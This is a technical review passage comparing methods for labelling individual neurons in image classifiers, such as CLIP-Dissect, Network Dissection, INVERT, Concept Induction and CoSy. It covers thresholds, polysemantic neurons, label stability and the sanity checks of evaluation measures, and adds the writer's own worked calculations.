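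The cut-off of 0.16 holds only for the list of 20,000 common words. Dorszewski and colleagues used the same list and also labelled a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but they set the threshold at each layer's mean score, so the two rules can be compared. Under their rule, 1,649 of the roughly 3,900 neurons passed (42%), compared with 77.8% under the fixed cut-off. The number of neurons counted as interpretable depends at least as much on the choice of threshold as on the network.

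Using the mean also left in some odd words. Dorszewski and colleagues had 1,450 different words left after thresholding across all their networks. They classed 127 of these as "abstract", including "itinerary" and "habit", and 34 as "unknown", including "aaa" and "slashdot".

A cut-off could instead come from artificial neurons that have no meaning. The user would add a few hundred of them to the run, each with 100 random probing images as its top images, and keep a real neuron's label only if it scores higher than, say, 95% of the artificial neurons' labels. The cut-off would then adjust to the word list, the images and the CLIP model. This method is the writer's suggestion and is untested. It would show only that a label scores better than chance, not that it is right.

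### One neuron, several subjects

Any one-word label is partly wrong for a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. *Beyond Top Activations* shows a neuron in the ResNet-50 that is active for both trains and invertebrates. Two evaluators who saw five trains and five insects under the label "train" should answer "maybe", so some of the half points in the first study may have come from such neurons.

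SoftWPMI tends to pick a word for only one of the subjects (again the writer's own calculation). Suppose "train" has CLIP similarity 0.30 to half of the neuron's 100 top images and 0.20 to the other half, mixed evenly through the ranking. Hard WPMI adds up the similarities, so before it subtracts the layer's average, any vaguer word with similarity above 0.25 to all the images would beat "train". With soft weights and a list of 20,000 words, the vaguer word needs about 0.26. If "train" wins, the reader gets a clear label that fits only half of the images and no sign that the other half are different.

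Oikarinen and Weng also tried labeling neurons with pairs of words. For each neuron, they paired up the 100 best single words, joined each pair into one text, and scored it with CLIP. They found the results promising but inconsistent, and the method slow to compute. Joined texts also don't suit polysemantic neurons well. CLIP will match "train insect" best to a picture that contains both, but the neuron responds to pictures of either one.

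Compositional Explanations and INVERT can express "or" directly. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the probabilities that an image shows each concept, the predicted activation for "$t_1$ or $t_2$" is $1 - (1 - c_1)(1 - c_2)$. The weights in Linear Explanations can also show that the neuron responds more strongly to one concept than to the other. The table compares explanations that use one concept with those that use several. It reports the correlation between predicted and real activations, with SigLIP in place of human raters.

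| Method | ResNet-50, one concept | ResNet-50, several | Transformer, one concept | Transformer, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, from SigLIP | 0.241 | 0.377 | 0.297 | 0.349 |
| Linear Explanations, from annotations | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.270 | 0.324 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.234 | 0.134 | 0.110 |
| Network Dissection, then Compositional Explanations | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.034 | 0.047 |

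The first row gives an idea of how much the one-word limit lowers the correlation. On the ResNet-50, going from one concept to an average of 4.7 raises the correlation by more than half. On the transformer, the descriptions use only 1.8 concepts on average, and the correlation rises by less than a fifth. One-word labels therefore suit some networks much better than others. One transformer neuron seems to respond only to mountain goats, with a correlation above 0.5 in the human study, while the researchers saw no very high correlations in the ResNet-50.

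A weighted sum is harder to read and to check. Each concept needs its own human ratings, so the crowdsourced study used only one-concept versions, and the evidence that longer descriptions do better comes only from SigLIP. Longer descriptions also don't always help. INVERT's three-concept formulas did worse on the transformer than its single class names. Another method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and describes each separately. On the ResNet-50, it scored 0.151 with up to 15 concepts, while CLIP-Dissect's single words scored 0.190 on the same test.

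### Neurons that respond to an absence

Some neurons become more active when something is missing from the picture. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. They report that this is common in image classifiers. For instance, a network can recognise an Irish setter partly by the lack of another breed's snout.

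Such a neuron needs negative weights from earlier neurons that detect the unwanted concept, and some other input that keeps it active when that concept is absent. Suppose a neuron receives +2 from a dog detector and −3 from a detector for spaniel snouts. Its total input is 2 for a setter, −1 for a spaniel and 0 for a car. Its top images all show dogs other than spaniels, so CLIP-Dissect would probably label it "dog" or "setter", and raters looking at those images would agree.

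Adding "no spaniel" to the word list wouldn't help, because CLIP barely distinguishes a word from its negation. Ratings over the whole range would lower the score of "dog", since spaniels are dogs but don't activate the neuron. However, those ratings wouldn't show what suppresses the neuron.

Weighted sums can miss the absence as well. Many networks set negative values to zero, a step called ReLU, after which the spaniel and the car both have activation 0. Hesse and colleagues point out that Linear Explanations uses the values after ReLU in such networks, so it can't distinguish a concept that suppresses the neuron from one that doesn't activate it. They also distinguish suppression from the "not" in Compositional Explanations, which records that a neuron's active regions don't overlap with a concept in the probing images. This can happen even if the concept has no effect on the neuron.

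They illustrate the problem with a small network they built by hand, so they knew how it worked. One of its outputs measures rightward motion minus leftward motion between two frames. The inputs that activate this output most contain rightward motion and don't show that leftward motion matters. The inputs that lower it most contain leftward motion.

The writer's own extension applies the same idea to CLIP-Dissect. The user records the values before the ReLU, reverses their sign, and runs the method again, so that the 100 images with the lowest values become the top images. In the example above, the second label should be "spaniel". Something else in those photographs could still explain the low values, so the user needs to test the label against Hesse and colleagues' definition by adding the suspected concept to an image that activates the neuron and checking whether the activation falls.

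## Comparison with labels taken from annotated images

In Network Dissection, people annotate what the probing images show, rather than rating finished neuron labels, and a program chooses each neuron's label from their annotations. These labels don't depend on CLIP, so they can be used to check CLIP-Dissect's. The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same words and images.

### The same list and the same images

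Oikarinen and Weng ran such a matched comparison on the output neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Both methods used Broden's images and chose labels from Broden's concepts.

| Method | Exact accuracy, 267 neurons | mpnet cosine | Cosine from CLIP's text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 43.82% | 0.6697 | 0.8887 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 58.05% | 0.7024 | 0.9106 |

CLIP-Dissect named 155 neurons correctly and Network Dissection 117, a difference too large to be due to chance. This is surprising at first because only Network Dissection could use Broden's labels, and annotators had labelled many of the pictures with the same scene names that count as correct answers.

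The lead in mpnet cosine is much smaller, which means Network Dissection's wrong labels were closer to the truth than CLIP-Dissect's. Its inexact labels average 0.51 against CLIP-Dissect's 0.48 if the cosines cover all 365 output neurons, or 0.41 against 0.29 if they cover only the 267 (the writer's calculation).

Even with the same word list and images, the methods differ in two ways. Network Dissection uses an annotator's yes-or-no label for each concept, while CLIP gives every word a graded similarity to every picture. They also score the match differently, and Network Dissection's score looks badly suited to output neurons. An output neuron produces one number per picture instead of a map, so presumably a picture counts as active either everywhere or nowhere. The 0.5% threshold then gives every neuron the same number of active pictures, however rare its scene is.

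Suppose 100 pictures activate a neuron above the threshold, and the top 10 are all the attics in the collection. "Attic" scores 10/100, or 0.10. If 50 of the other 90 pictures show living rooms, out of 300 in the collection, "living room" scores 50/350, or 0.14, and becomes the label.

### Keeping the annotations and changing the score

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, provide a way to check this suspicion. Their method, INVERT, uses annotated images but needs no masks, only a record of which concepts each picture shows. It scores a concept $c$ for a neuron $f$ by the AUC:

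$$d(f,c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\,c(x)=0}\ \sum_{y:\,c(y)=1} \mathbf{1}[f(x) < f(y)]}{|\{x : c(x)=0\}| \cdot |\{y : c(y)=1\}|}$$

This score is computed over all pairs of one picture with the concept and one without. It is the share of pairs in which the picture with the concept activates the neuron more. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one about 0.5. The score uses the whole ranking, so it needs no threshold for what counts as active.

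Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Network Dissection on output neurons. Two of the networks they used were segmentation networks, which label every pixel and so produce a map for each class.

| Network | Task | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | segmentation | 95.06% | 98.77% |
| FCN | segmentation | 95.24% | 95.24% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet classes | 19.2% | 73.2% |
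| GoogleNet | ImageNet classes | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet classes | 19.1% | 86.9% |

Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect perform about equally well when a neuron's output is a spatial map, but Network Dissection does far worse when it isn't. Network Dissection relies on human annotation in both cases, so its poor results on classifier neurons come mostly from its need to match image regions. Its lower score than CLIP-Dissect on Places365 is therefore poor evidence that CLIP judges images better than annotators do.

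INVERT has weaknesses too. It got fewer class names right on these three classifiers than the 95% that CLIP-Dissect reached on a ResNet-50, even though INVERT had the true class of every picture. The networks differ, but the AUC could easily cause such errors. Suppose (this is the report's own example) that a husky neuron ranks 48 of 50 huskies at the top of 50,000 pictures and two badly lit ones at about the 20,000th place. Those two lower the AUC for "husky" to about 0.984. If all 50 malamutes rank in the top 500, "malamute" scores at least 0.99 and becomes the label. SoftWPMI uses only the top 100 pictures, so the two badly lit huskies wouldn't affect it.

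The AUC also tends to choose narrow labels. Bykov and colleagues added 473 broader categories, such as "truck", to the 1,000 ImageNet classes and let INVERT combine up to three concepts. They then required the label to cover at least a minimum share of the images. One hidden neuron in a ResNet-18 got these labels:

| Minimum share | Label | Share of images covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.960 |
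| 0.5% | recreational vehicle or truck, but not pickup | 0.7% | 0.923 |
| 1% | public transport or motor vehicle, but not car | 1.6% | 0.823 |

With the same neuron, images and annotations, changing one setting widened the label from three kinds of large vehicle to most things with an engine. All three labels describe the neuron to some extent, so the labels from two methods can differ in this way without either being wrong.

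Bykov and colleagues also test each label for statistical significance, checking whether pictures with the concept activate the neuron differently from pictures without it. The test removes plainly bad labels, such as one with a p-value of 0.35. But INVERT picks the best of at least 1,473 concepts, so the usual cut-off of 0.05 is far too lenient. A simple correction for that many comparisons would lower the cut-off to about 0.00003.

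### Labelling the same neuron a hundred times

A neuron's label is of little use if swapping a few probing images changes it. Yan and colleagues measured how often this happens. They drew a new probing set from the original at random, with replacement, so that some images appeared several times and about 37% not at all. They labelled the neurons using the new set, repeated the whole process 100 times, and counted how often each neuron received each label.

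The first table gives the average share of runs in which a neuron received its most frequent label. The second gives the average number of labels needed to account for 90% of the runs.

| Share of runs won by the top label | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |

| Labels needed for 90% of runs | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-base |
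|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |
| Network Dissection | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |

Network Dissection was more stable on the ResNet-50 and far more stable on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. For the transformer, Yan and colleagues had to rebuild a map by putting each patch's value back in its position in the image. On ConvNeXt, Network Dissection was less stable, and its most common label appeared in just over a quarter of the runs.

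Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection may be steadier because it uses the location of the neuron's activity in the picture. The amount of data could matter just as much, though this explanation and its figures are this report's own. After resampling, SoftWPMI's top 100 places hold about 63 different photographs, and two runs share only about 40. Network Dissection keeps the top 0.5% of all positions, which for 10,000 pictures with maps of 7 by 7 is 2,450 positions. Running CLIP-Dissect with several hundred top images would help separate the two explanations, although neither accounts for ConvNeXt.

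Stability is also a different thing from accuracy. A program that called every neuron "building" would win all 100 runs.

The word list is a simpler explanation for the abstract labels. Yan and colleagues show ResNet-50 neurons that CLIP-Dissect labelled "fostering" and "bibliographic", and conclude that it prefers abstract concepts while Network Dissection prefers concrete ones. Nobody can outline "bibliographic" in a photograph, so the word almost certainly came from a list of common English words rather than from Broden. With Broden's list, CLIP-Dissect couldn't have produced either label. For a further set of examples, they gave both methods Broden's images and concepts to improve the comparison, which implies that the first set lacked this control. The wider list was also useful, because it let CLIP-Dissect label neuron 89 "birding", which Network Dissection missed.

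Changing the number of images has a larger effect than resampling them. In the experiment with 100 to 50,000 probing images, the "signage" and "python" neurons each got three different labels in four runs. Yan and colleagues take these examples as a sign that labels improve with more data. But the run with 100 images was bound to go badly, because every neuron's top 100 images were then the whole probing set. Only the small differences in weight between the first-ranked image and the last distinguished one neuron from another, and with equal weights every word would have scored exactly zero.

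Yan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the set of labels that a user collects from the runs. If the set accounts for 95 of 100 runs, the probability that it contains the right label is at least the probability that no more than four runs give a wrong label. This is 99.7% if each run has a 1% chance of error, but only 44% if the chance is 5% (the writer's calculation). On the ResNet-50, a third of the runs did not return CLIP-Dissect's top label, so the guaranteed probability for a typical neuron is close to zero. The proof also assumes that the runs are independent, although they all draw on the same photographs. If the original photographs show no striped shirts, none of the 100 new sets drawn from them will.

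### Two annotated collections, two sets of labels

Network Dissection does badly on the harder test of replacing the whole collection of annotated images. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) labelled 123 neurons of a Places365-trained ResNet-18 twice, first with ADE20K and then with Pascal. Both are parts of Broden and have human annotations of objects and their parts. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons.

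| Neuron | Label from ADE20K | Score | Label from Pascal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

The differences in the first two rows are harmless because the collections use different names for similar things. The other rows would mislead anyone who saw only one of the labels. Every score in the table passes Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, so the cut-off would not exclude the misleading labels.

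Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because the collections' contents differ. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. They also considered that the neurons might be polysemantic, in which case neuron 239 would respond to both pool tables and horses. But they found that the label from one collection usually scores below 0.04 on the other, which is evidence against this explanation.

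That test is weak for rare concepts, which can't score well whatever the neuron does. Suppose the dogs in ADE20K fill 4% of the area of the pictures they appear in. They would cover 0.02% of the dataset's total area, while a neuron's active regions cover 0.5%. Even a perfect dog detector would score at most 0.02/0.5, or 0.04 (the writer's calculation). Some of the 60 neurons may well respond to both concepts.

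A second experiment suggests that the annotations themselves reflect the collection they come from. For 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each collection, ADE20K and Pascal, to find the direction in the network's activations that best detects the concept. The classifiers worked well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078. For "bag" it was 0.006, which means the two directions were nearly unrelated.

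CLIP-Dissect also depends on the probing images, as its drop in accuracy with CIFAR-100 showed, but its user can change the images and keep the same words. Annotated images come with their own labels, so a user who switches to a different collection is limited to the concepts its annotators chose to mark. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a collection that resembles the network's training data, but for many networks no such annotated collection exists.

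### Road neurons labelled "bedroom"

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) report the sharpest disagreement between the two kinds of label. They trained a ResNet-50V2 to sort ADE20K pictures into ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, bedrooms, highways and skyscrapers, and used three methods to label the 64 neurons in one of its last layers.

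**Concept Induction**, their own proposal, starts from two groups of pictures for each neuron. Pictures in the positive group activate the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum, and those in the negative group to at most 20%. A logic program then searches a hierarchy of about two million classes, built from Wikipedia, for a class or pair of classes that covers the objects in the positive pictures but not those in the negative ones. The program takes each picture's objects from the names that ADE20K's annotators recorded.

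GPT-4 received the same object names for similar groups of pictures and described what set the positive group apart. CLIP-Dissect produced 22 different labels from its list of 20,000 common words, without using annotations.

To test a label, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for it and showed the network most of the results. They call a label confirmed if at least 80% of these pictures activate the neuron. Concept Induction labeled neuron 1 "cross walk", and 165 of 186 new pictures (88.7%) activated the neuron, which confirmed the label. By the usual count, Concept Induction had 19 different confirmed labels, GPT-4 had 14 and CLIP-Dissect had 5.

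Testing labels on new pictures is a strength of this study, but the criterion is too easy to meet because it ignores the pictures that don't fit the label. Neuron 43 passes with "central reservation", the strip between the lanes of a highway, because it activates on 95.5% of the pictures found for that label, but it also activates on 85.0% of the pictures found for other labels. Neuron 18 passes as "slope" with Concept Induction, "dining" with CLIP-Dissect and "outdoor scenery" with GPT-4. In each case it also activates on about 70% to 75% of the other pictures, so almost any label has a good chance of passing.

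It isn't clear what counts as activating a neuron. The table captions set the threshold at 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, but the reported numbers are inconsistent with that. The tables list 54.4% of non-matching images as activating neuron 8, and the median activation for all non-matching images is 0.32. If more than half of them reached 80% of the maximum, the maximum could be at most 0.40, yet the median for matching images is 5.34. The tables probably count any activation above zero.

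A fairer measure compares the pictures found for a label with those found for the method's other labels. The writer calculated the counts in the last two columns from the published rates, excluding neurons that were never active.

| Method | Neurons confirmed | Different labels confirmed | Own pictures activate less often than others | Own pictures lead by 40 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
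| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 | 11 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 4 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 31 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

GPT-4 beats Concept Induction on every measure except the number of different labels. That measure is unfair because a method that correctly labels three neurons "bedroom" gets credit for only one. CLIP-Dissect comes last on every measure, so this unfairness doesn't explain its poor result.

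The length of the lists doesn't explain the result either. Concept Induction can use a class only if annotated objects fall under it, and Dalal and colleagues linked objects to classes by exact name. Most of the two million classes could therefore never be used. The remaining classes helped because they named things that people had found in these pictures.

Nor is CLIP-Dissect's problem that it named whole scenes where Concept Induction named objects. GPT-4 also answered mostly with scenes, such as "bathroom" and "street scene", and had the most confirmed neurons. Many of CLIP-Dissect's labels are simply wrong:

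| Neuron | CLIP-Dissect | Own pictures that activate it | Concept Induction | Own pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | bathroom | 2.0% | mountain, bushes | 87.0% |
| 48 | bedroom | 8.9% | road | 100% |
| 51 | bedroom | 4.5% | road, car | 98.8% |
| 54 | dining | 13.7% | skyscraper | 98.7% |

CLIP is unlikely to cause these errors, since it easily distinguishes roads from bedrooms. Subtracting the layer's average can't cause them either. If a neuron's top images show roads, "bedroom" fits them worse than it fits the layer on average, so it scores below zero, while "road" scores above zero.

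Labels drawn at random should do worse than the others' pictures about half the time, and CLIP-Dissect's labels did so for 31 of 48 neurons. The run may have had an error, such as the program reading the images in one order for CLIP and in another for the network, but we can't confirm this or rule it out from the published figures. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the scene neurons correctly in the Places365 test, where it had far more scenes to choose from, so 5 against 19 is a poor estimate of how the two approaches compare in general.

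In a second evaluation in the same study, Concept Induction and CLIP-Dissect performed almost equally well. For each label, Dalal and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the concept from the activations of all 64 neurons together. Linear classifiers were right on average 91.5% of the time for Concept Induction's concepts, 91.6% for CLIP-Dissect's and 87.6% for GPT-4's. With non-linear classifiers, the averages were 92.6% for CLIP-Dissect and 91.5% for Concept Induction.

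This doesn't show that CLIP-Dissect's labels are correct, because the classifiers don't use the pairing of labels with neurons. The network learned to recognise bedrooms, so a classifier can detect a bedroom from its activations even if the label "bedroom" is attached to a road neuron. Dalal and colleagues argue that Concept Induction's average is lowered by its larger number of concepts, 69 against 22, and that its best 22 average 96.0%. But a random 22 would have about the same average as all 69, and choosing the best 22 by their test results would raise any method's average.

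### Masks drawn by a model

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, by La Rosa and Gilpin, takes an approach between human annotation and CLIP's scores for whole images. It keeps Network Dissection's comparison of regions but uses a segmentation model to draw the masks. The user writes a list of concepts, and the model marks where each one appears, including concepts that nobody annotated for it.

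They tested how much this changes the labels on 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with ADE20K as the probing images. They split each neuron's activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest, and gave each range a formula of up to three concepts. The formulas from human masks and model masks used the same list.

| Range of activations | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
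|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts shared by the two formulas | 86% | 91% | 82% | 70% | 56% |

The agreement is weakest for the highest activations, which are the only ones CLIP-Dissect uses. At those activations, the model's formulas had a higher average intersection over union (0.079) than the human ones (0.070), although each set was measured on its own masks.

La Rosa and Gilpin found that some mismatches were plain errors by the model, which often mislabeled upright tanks as arcade machines. In others, the two labels named the same object. For example, one neuron was labeled "cdplayer" using human masks and "videoplayer" using the model's masks. To sort the mismatches, they checked whether a dictionary of word relations grouped both concepts under a useful common heading, and how often the concepts appeared in the same pictures.

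| Relation between the two concepts | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| Common heading in the dictionary | 4% |
| Together in more than 75% of the pictures | 8% |
| Together in 50% to 75% | 17% |
| Together less often or never | 19% |

La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the first two rows, a quarter of the mismatches, to different levels of detail in the annotations, such as "mountain" and "hill". Two fifths of the mismatches are in the last row, where at most one of the concepts can describe most of the pictures well, and possibly neither does. One neuron seemed to respond to shops, but ADE20K has no label for them, so both versions gave it a related concept. After the researchers added "shop" to the list, the model could mark shops and the overlap rose. With human masks, someone would have had to go through the whole collection again to mark them.

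Annotations from the wrong subject can produce irrelevant labels. La Rosa and Gilpin also used ADE20K's indoor and street scenes to label the neurons of a network trained to recognise bird species. The best-matching labels included "pool table", with a score of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. People rated the relevance of such labels at 1.51 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for labels from bird pictures and a list of bird terms. The neuron labelled "pool table" does respond to pool tables, but that does not help the user understand how the network recognises birds.

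### Telling an error from a second description

When an annotated label and a CLIP label disagree, the user can test them on pictures that fit only one of the two. Oikarinen and Weng show a neuron that CLIP-Dissect called "kayaking" and Network Dissection called "water". Both labels fit photographs of kayaks on a river, so the top images don't show which is better. The user can instead test the neuron on pictures of lakes without boats and of kayaks on a car roof. If the empty lakes activate the neuron as strongly as the river photographs do, "water" is right and "kayaking" is too narrow, but if they leave it inactive, "water" is too broad.

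When two labels differ only in generality, both are usually partly right, and the better one depends on what the reader needs. For example, neuron 43 in the study by Dalal and colleagues has the labels "highways" and "central reservation", and a central reservation is part of a highway. All of the "highways" pictures activated the neuron, compared with 61.9% of the other pictures. The gap was much smaller for "central reservation", so the broader label is better supported.

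When the two labels name things that seldom appear together, such as "road" and "bedroom", one can't simply be a more general version of the other, and the user should test both. For neuron 48, the test clearly supports "road", because road pictures always activate the neuron and bedroom pictures hardly ever do. Nobody has published the test for "pool table" and "horse". If pictures of pool tables and pictures of horses both activate the neuron strongly and other pictures don't, the neuron is polysemantic and each method has found one of the two things it responds to, so the user should keep both labels.

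## Automatic tests of the labels and the models inside them

Hand-picking pictures to decide between two labels takes too long for a whole network, so researchers usually use a program to score the labels. Many of these programs contain CLIP or a similar model. If that model makes the same error that produced a wrong label, that label can pass the test.

A stripe neuron with the wrong label "zebra", an error that CLIP's associations can cause, is a good case for judging these tests.

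### Class names as an independent answer

The correct answers in the class-name test don't depend on CLIP, because they are the class names from the network's training task. Exact accuracy can be computed without another model, and the mpnet cosine uses a text-only encoder.

The cosine from CLIP's text encoder is less independent of CLIP-Dissect, which also uses CLIP. If CLIP gives two words nearly the same vector, their columns in the matrix $P$ are nearly the same, so CLIP-Dissect can easily pick the wrong one. But the cosine between the two words is then close to 1, so the mistake barely lowers the score (this argument is the writer's own).

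The choice of encoder can also change a ranking. For the output neurons of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng report these scores:

| Method | Cosine from CLIP's text encoder | mpnet cosine |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 words | 0.7900 | 0.5257 |
| MILAN | 0.7080 | 0.2788 |
| Network Dissection | 0.6929 | 0.2952 |

MILAN scores higher than Network Dissection when the test uses CLIP's encoder, but lower when it uses mpnet. CLIP-Dissect is well ahead of both methods with either encoder, so its lead doesn't come from using CLIP in the test.

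WPMI's results on these neurons are probably a little too good, since Oikarinen and Weng also tuned its settings on the same neurons. This objection applies less to the comparison with Network Dissection on a Places365 network.

The test can show that CLIP confuses two class names, but it can't detect the "zebra" error, because ImageNet has no "stripes" class and so no output neuron whose correct label is "stripes".

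### Predicting an image's class from a neuron's label

Oikarinen and Weng also tried a test for hidden neurons. It checks whether the label of one important neuron is enough to guess what class an image belongs to:

1. The network classifies an image as class $c$.
2. For each neuron $j$ in the last hidden layer, the program multiplies the activation by $W_{c,j}$, the neuron's weight in the score for class $c$. It selects the neuron with the largest product.
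3. It compares that neuron's label with all the class names and predicts the most similar one. The similarity is the average of the mpnet cosine and the cosine from CLIP's text encoder.

On the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, this method predicted the right class for 10.28% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.36% with Network Dissection's and 2.31% with MILAN's. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Oikarinen and Weng didn't expect high accuracy, because the neuron that contributes most to a prediction often represents something other than the class.

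Half of the similarity score here comes from CLIP, so the score may favour labels chosen using CLIP. Using mpnet alone would remove this overlap with almost no downside. The word lists probably matter more than the overlap, because Broden lacks ImageNet's class names. Network Dissection therefore often has no label close to the right class, however well it describes the neuron.

This test can even favor the mistaken label "zebra" for a stripe neuron. On an image of a zebra, the stripe neuron may well contribute most to the network's decision. The label "zebra" then gives the right class, while the correct label "stripes" does so only if the two text encoders place it closer to "zebra" than to any other class name, such as "tiger".

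### CoSy: testing a label on generated pictures

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test labels without comparing them to a right answer. They reason that if a label is good, pictures of what it names should activate the neuron more than other pictures do. The test has three steps:

1. An image generator makes pictures of the label. For networks trained on objects, the generator is Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), with the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. Kopf and colleagues typically used 50 pictures per label.
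2. The generated pictures and a control set of real photographs go through the network. The program records the neuron's average activation on each picture, which gives a list $A_1$ for the generated pictures and a list $A_0$ for the controls.
3. The program measures how far apart the two lists are.

It uses two measures for this. One is the AUC from INVERT, computed with generated pictures in place of annotated ones.

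The mean activation difference, or MAD, shows how much more the generated pictures activate the neuron, in standard deviations of the control activations:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean}(A_1) - \text{mean}(A_0)}{\text{sd}(A_0)}$$

The method easily separates correct labels from random ones. Kopf and colleagues tested it on 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet networks. The true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. The MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for the true names and close to zero for the random ones.

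They then compared three labelling methods on 50 random neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's list contained the 20,000 common words and the class names of the network's training set. The table gives the average AUC.

| Network | Training set | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
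| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are about equally good on the four convolutional networks, where the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The methods differ clearly only on the two transformers, with one doing better on ViT-B/16 and the other on DINO. By MAD, CLIP-Dissect came first on every network except ViT-B/16. Kopf and colleagues warn that the AUC may favour INVERT, which chooses its labels by maximising an AUC.

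MILAN's scores are close to those of random labels. The generator may partly explain this, because MILAN produces descriptions that are hard to draw, such as "white areas" and "nothing". FALCON also scored about 0.5 on a ResNet-18. Kopf and colleagues had switched off its filters because they would have left fewer than 50 neurons to compare, so FALCON had to label neurons it would normally skip.

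### CLIP inside the image generator

This test involves CLIP in two places. Kopf and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the prompt, by measuring how similar the generated pictures were to real photographs of the same class. This probably matters little, because with SDXL and ImageNet classes the average similarity was between 0.70 and 0.72 for four of the five prompts. Only "a painting of" did clearly worse, at 0.64. However, the chosen prompt produced the most uniform pictures, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.89 between pictures of the same class, so the neuron is tested mainly on typical close-ups.

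The image generator, SDXL, also uses CLIP. It turns its prompt into vectors with two text encoders, one from OpenAI's CLIP and one from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. If both encoders fail to distinguish two meanings, SDXL may be unable to draw the difference. For example, it might draw both birds and machines for "crane".

Sharing an encoder with CLIP is a less serious problem than sharing CLIP's similarity scores, because the generator learned during its own training which pictures go with which text vectors. It can draw a zebra as long as the vector for "zebra" is distinct from the others, even if that vector also has a high similarity to striped shirts. The test should therefore expose many of CLIP's errors. For example, CLIP-Dissect labeled a neuron "juvenile" that LINE labeled "sea lion". Pictures generated from "juvenile" would probably show children or various young animals,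 which would activate a sea lion neuron only weakly.

The "zebra" label would still pass, because pictures of zebras contain stripes. In an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of 50,000 control photographs show stripes, 50 of those show zebras, and the neuron has activation 1 on striped pictures and 0 on all others. Generated pictures of zebras and of stripes all activate it, so both labels get an AUC of 0.98. A generator without CLIP would give the same result, because the problem is with the measure.

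### Sanity checks for the measures

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows that this weakness is general. It tests 18 measures by taking a neuron and its correct concept, then introducing errors into the record of which images show the concept.

The **missing labels test** marks the concept as absent from a random half of the images that show it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The **extra labels test** marks the concept as present in random other images until about twice as many are marked, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score after either change. The paper counts a drop only if it exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a measure passes if its score drops for more than 90% of the neurons in every test.

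The table shows the share of neurons for which the score fell, averaged over eight sets of neurons from vision and language models.

| Measure | Example of its use | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | raters judging top-activating images | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| AUC, as defined above | CoSy, INVERT | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | CoSy | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| WPMI | CLIP-Dissect, in a slightly different form | 95.9% | 58.8% |
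| Intersection over union | Network Dissection | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | *Linear Explanations* | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the closely related F1 score and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) passed both tests. Accuracy failed both. WPMI passed with some settings and failed with others. The results were almost the same when real broader categories replaced the random extra images.

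Rare concepts cause most of the failures. Suppose a neuron has activation 1 on the 50 images that show its concept and 0 on the other 49,950 (the calculation is the writer's own). Removing half the labels leaves 25 labelled images, which still have an average activation of 1. The average for the unlabelled images rises from 0 to only 0.0005, because just 25 of those 49,975 images are active. The difference between the averages falls from 1 to 0.9995, and the AUC falls by even less, but the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71.

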